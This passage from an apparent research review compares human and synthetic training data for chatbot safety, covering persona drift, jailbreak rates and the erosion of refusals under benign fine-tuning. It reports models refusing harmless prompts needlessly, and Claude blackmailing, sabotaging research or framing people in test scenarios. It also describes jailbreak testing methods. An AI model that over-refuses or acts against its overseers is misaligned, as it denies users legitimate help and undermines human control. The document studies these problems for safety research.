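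Jandaghi and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the next message in a conversation, and counted how often it ranked the real message first among several candidates. It did so 14.2% of the time when trained and tested on Persona-Chat, and 64.2% of the time when trained and tested on Synthetic-Persona-Chat. They interpret this as a sign that synthetic conversations are more coherent, but repetitive conversations would also be easier to predict. In a sample conversation they print, each speaker lists three favourite bands, and each time the other replies that those are all great bands and "I love them too."

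The skill did not transfer well to human conversation. After training on the synthetic corpus, the model ranked the right message first only 9.7% of the time on Persona-Chat, worse than the version trained on human dialogue. The problem was clearer in a model that wrote the next message itself. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between at each step, was 5 on synthetic conversations but 1,032 on human ones. A version trained on Persona-Chat had a perplexity of 122.5 on human conversations. These small models predate the current generation of chatbots, and a large pretrained model would probably adapt better. Still, testing a student model only on conversations from its own generator can hide poor performance on human ones.

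Persona information also helped less with synthetic dialogue. A simple word-matching search method found the next message 18.7% of the time in Persona-Chat without the personas and 36.9% with them. In the synthetic corpus, the rate rose only from 19.9% to 26.2%. Jandaghi and colleagues explain that the synthetic speakers express their personas less directly, while the crowdworkers tended to copy theirs. The smaller gain could also mean that the synthetic conversations depend less on who is speaking.

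Persona-Chat and the synthetic corpus covered nearly the same range of topics. A program that sorted conversations into increasingly specific topics found 27 broad ones in each corpus. It found 232 topics in Persona-Chat and 213 in the synthetic corpus at the second level, and 470 and 403 at the third. Safety data need variety at these finer levels because complaints about a cold pizza and an allergic reaction fall under the same broad topic but call for different replies.

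SODA shows that synthetic dialogue can also be more varied in its wording than human dialogue. Kim and colleagues measured how long a text runs before it starts repeating words, and report scores of 68.0 for SODA, 64.2 for BlendedSkillTalk, 63.0 for DailyDialog and 43.6 for Persona-Chat, whose conversations revolve around a few persona sentences. *ConvoGen* (2025) likewise found higher scores for generated conversations than for casual human ones, and suggested that the casual setting may explain the difference. Synthetic abuse can still be repetitive, as the insults in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* were.

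SODA also did well when people compared it with human-written dialogue. Kim and colleagues drew 300 dialogues each from SODA, DailyDialog (taken from websites for English learners) and BlendedSkillTalk (crowdsourced). Workers on Mechanical Turk chose the better of two dialogues on six criteria: natural flow, dependence on earlier turns, staying on topic, speakers who don't contradict themselves, specificity and overall quality. They preferred SODA to DailyDialog on all six, and to BlendedSkillTalk on all but dependence on earlier turns, where the difference was not statistically significant.

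The 74 workers often disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.25. Random disagreement tends to push results towards a tie, so it can't explain a clear preference for SODA, but a bias the workers shared could. For example, SODA's utterances are 10% to 18% longer on average, which may have made them seem more specific. Kim and colleagues had also removed repetitive, incomplete and unsafe conversations from SODA before the comparison. SODA's speakers had no detailed personas, so the workers could judge only whether speakers contradicted themselves, not whether they matched a description.

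### Persona drift in long conversations

SODA's dialogues average fewer than eight turns, which gives a speaker little time to fall out of character. Longer role-play is less stable. According to the review of earlier work in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. A likely cause, described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the persona instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so they influence the model's output less and less.

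*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift in seven models over more than 100 rounds. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The user interviewed the character in one set of conversations and asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, in the other. The researchers stopped each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and gave the model the same test questions each time.

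In both settings, the models stayed in character less as conversations went on, and the decline was faster when the user wanted practical help. They lost the character's way of speaking and background knowledge, and broke the role more often, for example by calling themselves language models. Their answers to a personality questionnaire became less like the character's and more like those of the same model with no persona. Even the longest conversations filled less than three quarters of the models' context windows, so a lack of space did not cause the decline.

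Drift also affected safety. At the start, models playing a character complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one. They refused more of these requests as the conversation went on and the character faded. In the interviews, they also refused more harmless requests. When generating safety data, a model playing a furious customer may gradually become a polite assistant again, so the later turns would teach the chatbot little about persistent anger. How quickly this happens is uncertain, because the researchers tested fictional characters answering questions, not angry customers. Arguments may make the drift worse, since *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a finding that instructions to debate made personas less stable when several models talked together.

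An automatic check can detect some of this drift. *SPASM* (2026) asks the model a fixed set of questions about its persona before the conversation starts and again before every turn, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions don't influence the original. For an angry customer, a question might be "How do you feel about this restaurant?" A program then converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and measures how far they have moved from the first answers. The check relies on similar meanings producing similar numbers, and it could miss a customer who says they are furious when asked but thanks the chatbot in every message.

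Training the simulated speaker can reduce drift, though the evidence on methods is mixed. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped models keep their personas in longer conversations, and says that models trained to imitate examples tend to drift. But in *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated public meetings, fine-tuned speakers were more stable than speakers given only a prompt. On one measure, the average change between early and late turns fell from 0.128 to 0.080. Fine-tuning improved stability in 12 of 18 comparisons.

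More consistent dialogue can also be less diverse. In the reinforcement learning study, Llama 3.1 8B wrote more diverse dialogue than a Mistral model before training but scored lower on consistency. A developer who chooses a generator by its consistency score alone may get repetitive dialogue, such as a customer who makes the same complaint in every message.

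## Which data makes the trained model safer

Cleaner or more consistent dialogue doesn't necessarily produce a safer chatbot, so researchers have to train models on each kind of data and compare the models. Few have done this under equal conditions, and their results conflict. Machine labels did better than human labels in one well-controlled experiment, and human-written insults did better than generated ones in another. In several studies from 2026, the content of the training data made a large difference even when its source stayed the same.

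### What a fair test holds fixed

Suppose a restaurant trains one chatbot on 2,000 conversations that contractors wrote and another on 20,000 that a model generated, and the second chatbot is safer. The difference could be due to the source of the data or the quantity. If the generated conversations also covered more kinds of abuse, or the chatbots started from different base models, the restaurant would learn even less about the effect of the source.

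A fair test trains two models from the same base model, with the same number of examples, prompts and training recipe, and changes only whether people or a model wrote or labelled the examples. The same judge then scores both models. The judge should be a group of people or a classifier unrelated to the model that generated the synthetic data, since a related classifier may score the model trained on that data too highly. The test should also include harmless requests, to catch needless refusals.

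A test that uses the same prompts for both datasets leaves out one attraction of synthetic data, which is that a developer can generate situations no contractor thought of. Comparing whole datasets, each with its own prompts, is closer to the choice developers face, but it can't show which difference between the datasets produced the result.

### Machine labels and human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) came close to meeting all these conditions. The researchers trained two reward models on the harmlessness conversations that Anthropic had collected from its workers. Each conversation ended in two candidate replies. The first reward model learned from the workers' original choices, and the second learned from judgements of the same pairs by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. The researchers described the task to PaLM 2, asked which reply was better, and recorded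 the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". A language model's choice can depend on the order of the replies, so they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results.

Both reward models and both chatbots started from the smallest version of PaLM 2, and the chatbots went through the same reinforcement learning. People rated 64% of the starting model's replies as harmless, compared with 76% for the chatbot trained on human labels and 88% for the one trained on machine labels. The chatbot trained on machine labels therefore gave half as many harmful replies as the one trained on human labels, a statistically significant difference. The two kinds of labels were about equally good in a separate test of helpfulness, where people preferred the chatbot trained on machine labels to the starting model 63% of the time and the one trained on human labels 64% of the time.

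The machine labels may have worked better because the human labels were noisy. PaLM 2's choices on harmlessness matched the workers' at most 72% of the time, and when they differed, either could be wrong. But Anthropic's researchers had also often disagreed with the workers, so many of the workers' choices were at least debatable.

The labels also differed in format. PaLM 2's labels could show uncertainty, for example by giving 60% to one reply and 40% to the other, while each worker's label went entirely to one reply. The reward model trained on PaLM 2's labels could therefore learn which cases were close, and this extra information may explain some of its advantage. Human labels could provide the same information if developers kept several raters' votes for each pair of replies.

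Both chatbots learned from the same conversations, so the experiment tested the labels and not the dialogue. The raters judged these two chatbots only on harmlessness, not on needless refusals. When Lee and colleagues combined human and machine feedback, the result was no better than with human feedback alone.

*HRLAIF* (2024) found that machine labels were less accurate for some other types of prompt, which left the reward model poor at judging whether an answer was correct. That can become a safety problem too, for example if a chatbot wrongly tells a customer with a peanut allergy that the satay contains no peanuts.

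### Comparisons of whole datasets

The broadest claim for synthetic safety data comes from Enkrypt AI, a company that makes such data and sells AI safety products. *Efficacy of the SAGE-RT Dataset for Model Safety Alignment* compared a synthetic dataset with two established ones, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data. It reports that models trained on the synthetic data were less toxic, less biased and less likely to give harmful responses, and that they needed only a fraction as much data. The study's seven authors belong to the company's research team, and ML Anthology, a catalogue of research papers, lists the same seven for the paper that introduced the dataset.

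According to Enkrypt AI's *Novel Testing Approach Improves LLM Safety and Robustness* (2024), the dataset has nearly 50,000 entries. The pipeline splits categories of harm into narrower topics, combines each topic with a format such as a blog post, a story or a piece of code, and makes the resulting prompts progressively harder. A model with safety training and a model without it then answer each prompt, and the safety-trained model's answer becomes the preferred response.

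This was not a fair test of human against synthetic data because the three datasets have different prompts and sizes, and the established ones are partly synthetic. Ji, Hong and colleagues report in *PKU-SafeRLHF* that Llama models wrote that dataset's answers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) reports that GPT-4 helped the dataset's 28 human annotators. Models also wrote the replies in Anthropic's data. If the SAGE dataset does produce safer models, it could be because of its harder prompts or wider range of formats, which people could in principle write too.

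Which model writes the replies may matter as much as whether a person or a model writes them. *More is Less* (2025) compared replies from different sources to the same 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Models trained on their own replies, scored by a good reward model, resisted harmful requests better than those trained on replies from other sources. This may be because, when the good and bad replies come from two different models, the trained model can learn to imitate one model's style instead of learning what makes a reply safe. The SAGE pipeline and the preference data for Olmo 3 Think both pair good and bad replies from different models.

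Other evidence for synthetic data only compares a model before and after training on it. Enkrypt AI reports that training Mistral 7B on its data removed nearly all unsafe outputs while preserving performance on knowledge and mathematics tests. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Llama 2 gave far fewer unsafe replies, as scored by automatic judges, after training on synthetic adversarial examples. These results show that synthetic data can make models safer, but human-annotated data might have worked as well or better.

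Synthetic data can also make a model refuse too much. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that when developers simply ask a model for unsafe prompts, many of the results are harmless, and training on them leads to needless refusals. This is probably because the trained model sees refusals paired with harmless requests.

### When generated insults fall short

The best evidence for human data comes from a related task, detoxification, in which a model rewrites a rude sentence politely without changing its meaning. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, trained a small language model, BART, on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The human dataset was ParaDetox, whose toxic sentences came from people. For the first synthetic dataset, five language models each wrote toxic versions of the same neutral sentences. For the second, the same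 models started from negative film reviews.

All the trained models then rewrote the same human-written test sentences. An automatic score combined the rewrites' politeness, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning. The table gives the range across the five generators.

| Toxic half of the training pairs | Overall score | Different insults in the training data | Different insults left after rewriting |
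|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
| Models, from the same neutral sentences | 0.428 to 0.459 | 293 to 367 | 36 to 45 |
| Models, from film reviews | 0.322 to 0.362 | 326 to 386 | 40 to 49 |

Models trained on human data did better than those trained on synthetic data in every comparison. When the source text was the same set of neutral sentences, which is close to a fair test, training on synthetic data lowered the score by 5% to 11%. The drops were much larger with film reviews, at 25% to 33%, but the source text had changed there as well. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, also chose the output of the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of cases, excluding ties.

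Pletenev and colleagues blame the repetitive insults described earlier, but their counts only partly support this. The film-review data contained more distinct insults than the other synthetic data for every generator, yet produced much worse models. Those models lost points mainly for changing the meaning of the sentences. Among the datasets made from the same neutral sentences, the best result came from a generator that used 310 distinct insults, while one that used 342 did worse. Variety may still matter, but the number of distinct insults doesn't predict the trained model's quality.

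Like a chatbot, a detoxification model receives abusive text and has to produce something civil. If the training data contain few kinds of insult, either model could fail to recognise an unfamiliar one. But a detoxification model handles one sentence at a time and should preserve its meaning, whereas a chatbot should answer the customer, refuse if necessary and take earlier turns into account. BART is also small and old by current standards. A modern chatbot's pretraining data include a great variety of insults, so it depends less on the fine-tuning set for them.

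It also seems to matter which half of the pair a model writes. In 2024 the same three researchers had tried the reverse, pairing toxic sentences from people with neutral rewrites from a model. Student models trained on those pairs performed about as well as those trained on all-human data. For a restaurant, the equivalent would be pairing real customers' insults with calm replies from a model.

### Disagreeable users and calming replies

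Developers often train chatbots on warm, supportive dialogue, which can make them more likely to help with harmful requests. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether less pleasant users in the training data would prevent this. They trained four small models with LoRA and gave each 300 harmful requests. The jailbreak rate is the share of these requests that a model did not refuse.

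In the first experiment, each training set had 1,431 examples. Mistral 7B's jailbreak rate rose from 59.7% to 88.3% after training on EmpatheticDialogues, but fell to 44.3% after training on ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations. Crowdworkers wrote the dialogues in both, so the 44-point gap can't come from a difference between human and synthetic data. Training on a third set, in which the users were blunt and sceptical, lowered Mistral's rate to 43.3%. Only this set lowered the jailbreak rate of all four models, and the reduction was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, from 94.3% to 51.3%.

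These sources differed in many ways, so the second experiment started only from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the same conversations to produce three training sets. In the first set, it made only the chatbot's replies warmer. In the second, it made only the users more disagreeable, without adding new requests or unsafe content. A customer's "Could you tell me when my order will arrive?" might become "When is my order actually getting here?" In the third, it made the users disagreeable and the replies warm and calming. Each set had between 3,069 and 3,231 examples.

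| Jailbreak rate | Before training | Warm replies | Disagreeable users, original replies | Disagreeable users, calming replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

Training on the calming set gave every model a lower jailbreak rate than training on plain warmth. Compared with before training, the rates for SmolLM3 and Qwen still rose slightly, though by amounts that chance could explain. Training on disagreeable users with the original replies gave the lowest rate for three of the four models, but it made two models sound colder. The calming replies restored the warmth but usually left the models somewhat less safe than the original replies did.

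A second test used 265 prompts, many of them more elaborate attacks, and the results were less consistent. Cheung and Yang write that the calming set improved both measures for all four models, but by their exact figures, Qwen gave harmful replies to 37.7% of the prompts after training on the calming set and 32.1% after training on the plain warmth set. Only three of the eight comparisons between the two sets were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

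The results were stronger in a third experiment, which used 1,000 mental-health conversations per set. The calming version did better than plain warmth in all eight comparisons, and five of the differences were significant. Even so, Qwen's jailbreak rate rose from 51.0% before training to 66.0% after.

The study's design does not establish why the disagreeable users helped. Cheung and Yang did not train any model on the unmodified ShareGPT conversations. Plain warmth changed the replies, while the second set changed the users and kept ChatGPT's original replies, which may partly explain why it did better. They also chose disagreeableness after testing ten personality types on Llama with the same 300 requests, which may have inflated the Llama results. They did not use the other three models to make that choice.

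The scoring is another weakness. A program counted any reply to the 300 requests as a jailbreak if it contained none of about 30 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". Calming replies tend to include apologies, so the training may have taught the models some of the phrases the program looks for. When a user asked for the best way to torture someone, one trained model apologised, said it wasn't sure what the user meant and offered to help if they explained. Cheung and Yang present this as a warm refusal, but a human judge might disagree. But the phrases in the calming replies can't explain the whole effect, because the models trained on the original replies also improved.

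Models trained on the calming set scored 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points lower than the untrained models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Cheung and Yang did not test for needless refusals. They tried longer conversations only in a pilot with 50 examples, where the jailbreak rate was 2% for the calming set and 6% for plain warmth, a difference of two conversations.

### Replies that explain their reasons

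Anthropic found that the content of training data generated by its own model had a large effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) aimed to stop the company's model, Claude, from misbehaving as an agent that carries out tasks with little supervision. Their tests used fictional scenarios in which Claude could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases.

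The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 generated examples in which Claude resisted a temptation almost the same as the one in the test, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about its role and follow rules openly, and removed the instruction before training. Claude behaved well in both sets, but in the second it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best version of the second set reduced the rate to about 3%. Some of the comparisons were repeated with exactly 8,000 examples per set and gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

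Next they tried ordinary chats in which the user, not Claude, faced the dilemma. A restaurant manager might ask whether to backdate a hygiene record to keep the place open, and Claude would discuss the options and advise against it. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to around 1%. Getting the same reduction from examples that resembled the test took about 85 million tokens. The advice data also gave better results on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour, which suggests the model had learned something more general than how to pass one test.

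Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite its replies. To make the advice data, Claude wrote a user's message, revised it and drafted a reply. It then rewrote the reply using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. The misbehaviour rate was 2% when the researchers left out the revision of the user's message, but 19% when they left out the rewriting of the reply, hardly better than with no training at all.

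Kutasov and colleagues did not include a human-written comparison set, so people might be able to write equally good advice. However, a contractor who only picks the better of two replies gives the student model no reasons to learn from. The tests also covered serious misconduct by an agent, not rudeness or dangerous answers in a chat, and the researchers did not report whether the training increased needless refusals.

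Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned facts better from documents about the constitution than from the same documents converted into question-and-answer dialogues. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

### Adding values before the dialogue stage

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, introduced synthetic data even earlier, during pretraining. They selected about 10% of the documents in a pretraining collection, with half of the selected text harmful and half harmless. A language model read part of each document and added a short first-person comment based on a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. The aim was to expose the model to the future chatbot's character throughout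 pretraining, then use dialogue data to teach it to speak as that character.

They trained several versions of a model at 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. One version had no comments, one did not learn from the harmful documents, and others were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, only near the end, or both. All versions of a given size then received the same dialogue training. This comparison is much stricter than most, but it again lacks a human-written alternative to the comments.

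Models trained on the comments at any stage, even only near the end, resisted jailbreaks better than models trained without them. But the models' choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas changed only when the comments were present from the start. At 3 billion parameters, a model trained on them throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. At 1.7 billion, the difference was only about 2 points, so experiments on small models may miss benefits of this kind. The researchers inferred these choices from the probability the model gave each option, not from how it behaved in conversation.

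The benefit in moral dilemmas also depended on the dialogue data. Minder and colleagues compared two sets of dialogues with the same user prompts but different replies. One set kept the replies from the source datasets, while the other used new model-written replies that expressed the character from pretraining. The benefit appeared only with the new replies. Both sets of replies were synthetic, so the label "synthetic" would not have distinguished them.

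Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in the dialogue data from 0% to 60%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. Jailbreaks became much less successful as soon as the mixture included some safety examples, but results improved little beyond 5% (15,000 conversations in the standard mixture of 300,000). A larger share also did little for the moral dilemmas. Olmo 3 Think's 4% is close to the point where the gains levelled off, though the best share could differ for a larger model or other kinds of harm.

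The added comments did not appear to improve safety by making the models refuse everything. At the standard 10% share of safety examples, the smaller models refused 13.6% to 17.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the version. The comments mostly did not affect general abilities, apart from a small drop in the larger models trained on them near the end of pretraining. SafeLM, the model that declined to help with a diaper advertisement, resisted attacks better than any of the smaller models but refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. When Minder and colleagues gave SafeLM's base model their own dialogue training instead, it refused 17.3% of harmless prompts, but attacks succeeded more often.

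## Whether safety gains survive later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chatbot on benign data, such as a restaurant's menus and old orders, can undo much of its earlier safety training, so it may start answering harmful requests it used to refuse. This can happen with both human and synthetic data, and the size of the effect varies widely with the model, the new data and the training method.

### Measuring how much of a gain lasts

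To measure the loss, a developer needs three versions of one model: the base model (A), the safety-trained model (B), and the safety-trained model after benign fine-tuning (C). Each version answers the same prompts, and one classifier scores all the replies. If A, B and C stand for the percentages of unsafe replies, then

share of gain retained = (A − C) / (A − B)

Suppose 12% of the base model's replies are unsafe, safety training lowers this to 2%, and training on menus then raises it to 5%. The model has kept 7 of the 10 percentage points it gained from safety training, or 70%. A share of 0% means the model is back where it started, and a negative share means it has become less safe than its base model.

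Classifier errors affect the ratio less than they affect the rates. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all three versions, its errors shrink both differences by the same factor and cancel out. They don't cancel if the classifier is worse at judging one version than another. The ratio is also unstable when safety training produced only a small gain, because the denominator is then small.

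Hawkins and colleagues measured all three rates for four small models but did not calculate the ratio. Their version B was Meta's or Google's released chat model, which had been post-trained for much more than safety. They then fine-tuned each chat model with LoRA in one pass through Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with human-written answers and no intentionally toxic content.

Each version completed 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 came from its most severely toxic prompts, and 400 were about race, gender, age or religion. The RoBERTa hate-speech classifier scored the replies. The last column is calculated from the three rates in the paper's tables.

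| Model | Base (A) | Chat version (B) | After Dolly (C) | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | −97% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 117% |

Post-training had improved Llama 3.1 by 3.7 points, and only 0.5 remained after Dolly. A rate of about 7% on 2,400 prompts has a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so the true share of the gain that survived could be zero for Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. Gemma 2B was clearly worse after Dolly than its base model. Llama 2 lost none of its gain. Its share was above 100%, but the statistical analysis found no credible difference between its last two versions, so this doesn't mean that Dolly made it safer. Two of Microsoft's Phi models also became more toxic after Dolly, but they can't be compared with their base versions,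 which Microsoft has not released.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The models may forget their safety training, in which case they should return to their base rates, or they may pick up the patterns of the new data, in which case models trained on the same data should end up with similar rates. The second explanation fits the figures somewhat better. All six models started between 0.6% and 6.3% and ended between 5.8% and 8.8%. Of the four models in the table, Llama 2 had the highest base rate and ended lowest, while Gemma 2B had the lowest base rate and ended highest. But there are too few models to be sure which explanation is right.

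Some later fine-tuning removes much less of the safety gain. Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. A customer-support version of Gemma 2B had a toxicity rate of 2.4%, so it kept about 67% of the gain. A Chinese-language version of Llama 3.1 kept 62%, and a German one kept all of it. The uploaders used different data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show what preserved the gains.

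### Human and synthetic answers to the same questions

Dolly's answers are human-written, so these results don't show whether synthetic answers would do less damage. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* by keeping about 13,500 of Dolly's questions and changing who answered them. One dataset kept the human answers. In others, a single Llama 3.1 model answered everything, or four models from different developers each answered a quarter. The researchers made these synthetic datasets with small generators (7 to 10 billion parameters), medium ones (70 to 123 billion) and large ones such as GPT-4o.

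They then fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with LoRA. For the 8B model, they used only the human and small-model data. Each fine-tuned model received 886 plain harmful requests and 1,120 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts. The original 70B chat model graded the replies from 1 (a refusal or a safe reply) to 5 (detailed help that violates Meta's policy). The table shows the share of replies that scored 4 or 5.

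| Later training data | 8B, plain | 8B, jailbreak | 70B, plain | 70B, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 38.0% | 5.5% | 14.1% |
| Human | 47.2% | 54.5% | 23.7% | 48.4% |
| One small model | 3.9% | 66.3% | 7.7% | 64.1% |
| Several small models | 2.1% | 59.4% | 1.9% | 39.6% |
| One medium model | – | – | 5.9% | 21.9% |
| Several medium models | – | – | 4.5% | 28.8% |
| One large model | – | – | 3.5% | 30.1% |
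| Several large models | – | – | 6.0% | 50.8% |

On plain requests, fine-tuning on human data reduced safety by far the most, while synthetic data reduced it little. On jailbreaks, every dataset made both models less safe, and answers from one small model had the largest effect. A developer who tested only plain requests would wrongly conclude that the synthetic data was harmless.

Using several generators was safer than using one when the generators were small, but riskier when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that each large model handles risky requests differently, so mixing their outputs gives the student model conflicting examples. They did not test this explanation, and the mixed datasets also varied more in style.

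The same judge rated the quality of each reply from 1 to 5, ignoring safety. On jailbreak prompts, the 8B model scored 4.46 before further training, 4.39 after training on one model's answers and 4.10 after training on several models' answers, but only 2.70 after training on human answers. One reply from the model trained on human answers, a list of 52 nearly identical items, got the highest harm score and the lowest quality score. A harmful reply is more dangerous if it is also well written. The paper's figures imply that the share of the 8B model's jailbreak replies scoring at least 4 for both harm and quality was about 35% before further training, 57% after training on one model's answers, 46% after training on several models' answers and 20% after training on human answers.

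The judge may have exaggerated the difference in quality. In another part of the study, the untouched 70B model rated human-written news summaries about one point lower than machine-written ones on a similar five-point scale. It may therefore have penalised replies for sounding human. Dolly's human answers are also shorter, averaging 79 tokens, compared with 243 for the synthetic ones.

Human data had advantages on other measures. On a 100-point scale of word variety within replies, the 8B model's score rose from 75.1 to 76.6 after training on human answers, fell to 73.1 after training on one model's answers, and stayed about the same, at 75.5, after training on several models' answers. The range of meanings did not change significantly in any condition. Training on human answers or on several models' answers made the 8B model better at predicting human text, while training on one model's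 answers made it worse.

Schaffelder and Gatt also used the fine-tuned models as judges of news summaries. They measured self-preference as the judge's average preference for Llama's own summaries minus its average preference for all other summaries. For the 8B model, this was 0.258 before further training, 0.193 after training on one model's answers, 0.159 after training on several models' answers and −0.013 after training on human answers. For the 70B model, training on human answers reduced it from 0.238 to 0.060. Human data may therefore be useful for training a judge, even though it badly weakened the same model's refusals.

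### Unfamiliar answers and risky tasks

Human answers may have done so much damage partly because they were unlike the model's own output. The 8B model's median perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on other small models' answers and 7.0 on human ones. Training it to imitate Dolly's human-written answers would therefore require larger changes to the model.

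An experiment by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, supports this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, another instruction set, with either the original answers or the model's own. The model lost far less safety when trained on its own answers. On Dolly's questions, training on its own answers made it safer after one pass through the data, though slightly less safe after several. Fraser and colleagues describe both sets of original answers as human-written, but an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, so unfamiliar synthetic answers can also weaken refusals.

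A much larger comparison found little difference between Alpaca and Dolly. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models three times on each of five datasets, using LoRA and 1,600 examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, their threshold for weakened refusal, in all 21 runs on Alpaca and 18 of the 21 on Dolly. The median rise was 22 points for both datasets.

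The kind of task made more difference. A set of programming instructions weakened refusals in 15 of the 21 runs, while medical exam questions and school mathematics problems usually had little effect. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, where mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. SafeLM's developers measured its safety after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which may have been a fairly gentle test.

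Fine-tuning on role-play data can also make a model less safe. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) evaluated 95 models, each fine-tuned to play a particular character. Their average safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 98.46 to 74.78. A developer who trains a chatbot on role-play dialogue to make it more polite could therefore make it more willing to help with dangerous requests.

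### A hundred ordinary examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether extra safety training would make refusals last in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One copy of each model received 256 extra safety examples, and another received about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. Before any further training, neither copy of either model gave a harmful reply on the test set.

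The researchers then fine-tuned every version on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, adjusting all the weights. Harmful replies rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in the released Llama model. Both Llama copies with extra safety training started at zero, but the one with 256 safety examples rose to 85.7% and the one with 10,000 rose to 59.6%. The released Qwen model ended at 63.6%, and both Qwen copies with extra safety training ended higher, at 72.4% and 67.5%. A perfect safety score before the update did not reliably predict the score after it. Guo and colleagues did not test human-written refusals, so their experiment can't show whether safety gains from those would have lasted longer.

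One popular explanation for such losses is a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's weights. Some ordinary examples push the weights in much the same direction as harmful examples would, so removing those ordinary examples should protect the refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The table shows harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B.

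| Version before the update | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, but the harmful rate still exceeded 50% every time. Conflict therefore seems to worsen the loss of safety but not to be necessary for it.

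The training in this experiment was harsh enough that the 100 random examples also lowered the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the same number of examples barely affected MMLU, and only 2.4% of replies were harmful. LoRA only slowed the loss of safety, however, and after 5,000 examples the harmful rate reached 44.8%. It rose much less for Qwen, to 9.1%.

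### Why refusals are fragile

Another explanation, from the theoretical account in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply because it has little to correct later. A base model can already continue most openings, finishing a refusal after "I can't help with that" or giving instructions after "Step one". Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to start answering straight away, so it could quickly undo the change to those first tokens.

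Guo and colleagues partly reversed the damage without retraining by starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut harmful replies from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama copy with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the copy with 10,000 refusals. The phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the fine-tuned models must have kept much of what they needed to refuse.

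Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula for detecting a property from a model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each of eight chat models. They then applied each probe unchanged to fine-tuned versions of its model, 138 in total. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

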